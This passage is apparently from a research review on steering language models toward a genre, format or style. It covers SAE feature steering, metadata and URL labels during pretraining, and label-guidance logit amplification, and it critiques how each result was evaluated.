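Wang and colleagues tested whether features from chunk-level SAEs are better for steering. They added each feature's direction, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B at several strengths. A language model compared the result with the unsteered text without being told which SAE the feature came from. It rated movement toward the concept ($C$) and coherence ($H$), both from 0 to 100, which gave the score

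$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

For each of 1,000 features, the researchers kept the best score across all strengths. The Mean-Chunk SAE, which encodes the average activation of a passage, had the highest average score, above both token-level SAEs.

The score penalises incoherence only lightly. Unchanged text scores 50, while text that fully expresses the concept but has lost all coherence scores 70. Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the scores if the ratings are noisy, because it favours attempts that were rated too high by chance. Since this applies to every SAE, the ranking may still be right, but an average above 50 does not by itself show that steering worked. The concepts were whatever the features happened to represent, so the result is not specific to genre or register.

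In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) steer the kind of thinking in feedback on a student's code, which they call style. The kinds of thinking, such as recalling a fact, explaining it or evaluating the solution, are levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education. They had Claude write feedback at six levels for C++ exercises, and tested on exercise topics that were not in the training data.

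They trained separate SAEs on the query vectors of each attention head in one layer of Phi-3-mini. Queries help determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. For each level, the researchers averaged the SAE activations over examples to get a prototype $c_k$. The probability that new activations $z$ belong to level $k$ depends on their distance from each prototype:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_k \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - c_j \rVert}}$$

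They then moved $z$ in small steps that raised the probability of the target level, and decoded it back into a query vector. They didn't move $z$ straight to the prototype because doing so made the outputs too similar to each other.

As controls, they put examples in the prompt or applied the same procedure to the query vectors without an SAE. According to Claude's classifications, steering the plain query vectors often gave feedback that mixed several levels, while the SAE version reached the intended level more clearly. But the prototypes separated the levels only moderately, classifying 38% of examples correctly at the layer and sparsity used for steering, with 300 examples per level and chance at 17%. The least sparse SAE at that layer did better, at 43%, so greater sparsity does not seem to explain the separation. Claude wrote the training data and judged the results, so the method may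 have moved the text toward Claude's idea of each level.

### Training with a source label

Another way to control the kind of text is to put a label in front of each training document. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters, labelled each document with its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, it still received the labels but was no longer trained to predict them.

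A label lowers the loss mainly when it is present during testing. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with and without labels had about the same average loss on unlabelled sequences, but the models trained with labels did much better when they received the label.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that adding each web page's domain to its text during training improved benchmark scores but not perplexity. The 1.6-billion-parameter models were trained with the domains for the first 90% of training and on plain text for the last 10%. Their final perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training, but their average score on ten benchmarks was 56.7, compared with 55.7. Ordinary training gained as much from 50% more data.

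Fan and colleagues did find lower perplexity with web addresses, but they measured it while the addresses were present. Their follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, attributes the drop to copying, because the end of an address often contains words from the page's title. Such copying need not involve any knowledge of genre or source.

The follow-up also compared more detailed labels. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for 1.5-billion-parameter models, tested without any label.

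| In front of each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Topic and format, 24 categories of each | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, unlimited categories | 47.3 |
| The same five empty tokens every time | 47.1 |

The broad topic and format categories didn't help, but detailed ones did, which supports the idea that the 24 categories were too coarse. Of the labels that improved the scores, only full addresses visibly lowered the training loss. The empty tokens are the oddest case because they carry no information about the document. Fan and colleagues found that the pattern of attention from documents to these tokens differed by document quality, but not clearly by topic or format.

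Labels also change what the models write. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, starting the text with "en.wikipedia.org" lowered the toxicity of 4,096 generated passages. The effect was larger in the model trained with labels, but it also occurred in the ordinary model, perhaps because its training text contains web addresses too. The lower toxicity could come from a more formal register or from safer topics.

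Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of a label by comparing the logits with and without it:

$$u = u_{\text{plain}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{label}} - u_{\text{plain}})$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ is the same as supplying the label. If a contract label adds 2 to the logit of "shall", $\gamma = 1.5$ adds 3, which raises the word's probability from 1% without the label to about 17%. With $\gamma = 4$, it would reach 97%. Strong guidance can therefore harm the output, much as strong steering does. For example, with a fashion label and $\gamma = 4$, the model explained that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

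GPT-4o rated the continuations of 50 health prompts on coherence, accuracy and relevance. Guidance at $\gamma = 1.5$ with a health topic and "knowledge article" format raised the label-trained model's average from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10, while the ordinary model stayed at about 7.7. On history prompts with a *Britannica* address, the ordinary model gained more, going from 4.9 to 6.5 while the label-trained one went from 5.7 to 6.7. So training with labels did not always make the model easier to guide. The ratings also did not measure whether the text resembled an encyclopedia article.

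### Why label control says little about a particular feature

A label and an internal feature could change the output in similar ways through different mechanisms. When "Format: legal notice" appears at the top of a document, every later token can attend to it directly. Without the label, the model has to infer the format from the text, perhaps using a feature for legal text. The label could activate that feature, or it could change the predictions without activating it.

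Higuchi and colleagues' label-trained models used labels well but were worse than ordinary models at inferring the grammar from short texts. Training with labels may therefore make a model easier to control with a label but weaken the internal signal it would rely on without one.

Labels also combine several properties. A Wikipedia address suggests a neutral register, a standard layout, certain topics and fairly high accuracy. Even if a Wikipedia feature were active whenever the address was present, it might account for the address's effect on only one of these properties.

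Researchers could test the connection by giving a model the same text with and without the label. If the legal feature is more active with the label, they could hold it at the value it has without the label and measure how much of the label's effect disappears. If almost all of the effect disappears, the label works mainly through that feature. If little of it disappears, either the label works through other routes or the model has backup features. Fan and colleagues leave the comparison of activations with and without labels to future work.

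### Can format and style change separately?

Format includes headings, citations and speaker-turn markers, while style includes formality and sentence structure. Of these experiments, a set of examples from Fan and colleagues' label-trained model comes closest to separating the two. Fan and colleagues kept the topic fixed as entertainment, changed only the format label, and had the model continue "Paris is known for". With the label "news article", the model gave a composer's dates in a fairly objective tone. With "personal blog", it praised a musician more casually, and with "spam/ads", it promoted "many wonderful fairs".

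Fan and colleagues note that format labels had a subtler effect than topic labels. These examples differed mostly in style and content, since all three continuations were short prose passages without headings or other distinctive layout. The categories come from WebOrganizer, which defines format partly by style, so the labels do not separate format from style.

Kialy and colleagues used steering to change formality ratings in nine languages, but did not measure layout. Bricken and colleagues' features for chat logs promote both nicknames in angle brackets and casual words such as "lol", so they do not separate layout from tone. Devbunova varied layout and tone separately, but studied how a probe classified prompts rather than what a model wrote.

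Effects on style and format are especially hard to separate in generated text, because the model's predictions depend on what it has already written. If steering makes it write a nickname in angle brackets, the next words will probably be casual even if the researcher stops steering then. The feature may have changed only the format, and the casual style may have followed from the nickname.

When a steered model generates text, its earlier output influences its later predictions. One way to avoid this is to measure next-token probabilities on fixed texts. Researchers could use four versions of the same passage, formal and casual, each with and without headings. Steering with a format feature should make a heading more likely at the start of a new line in both the formal and casual versions, while leaving the probability of contractions such as "don't" about the same. Steering with a formality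 feature should make contractions less likely, with or without headings, and barely change the probability of a new heading.
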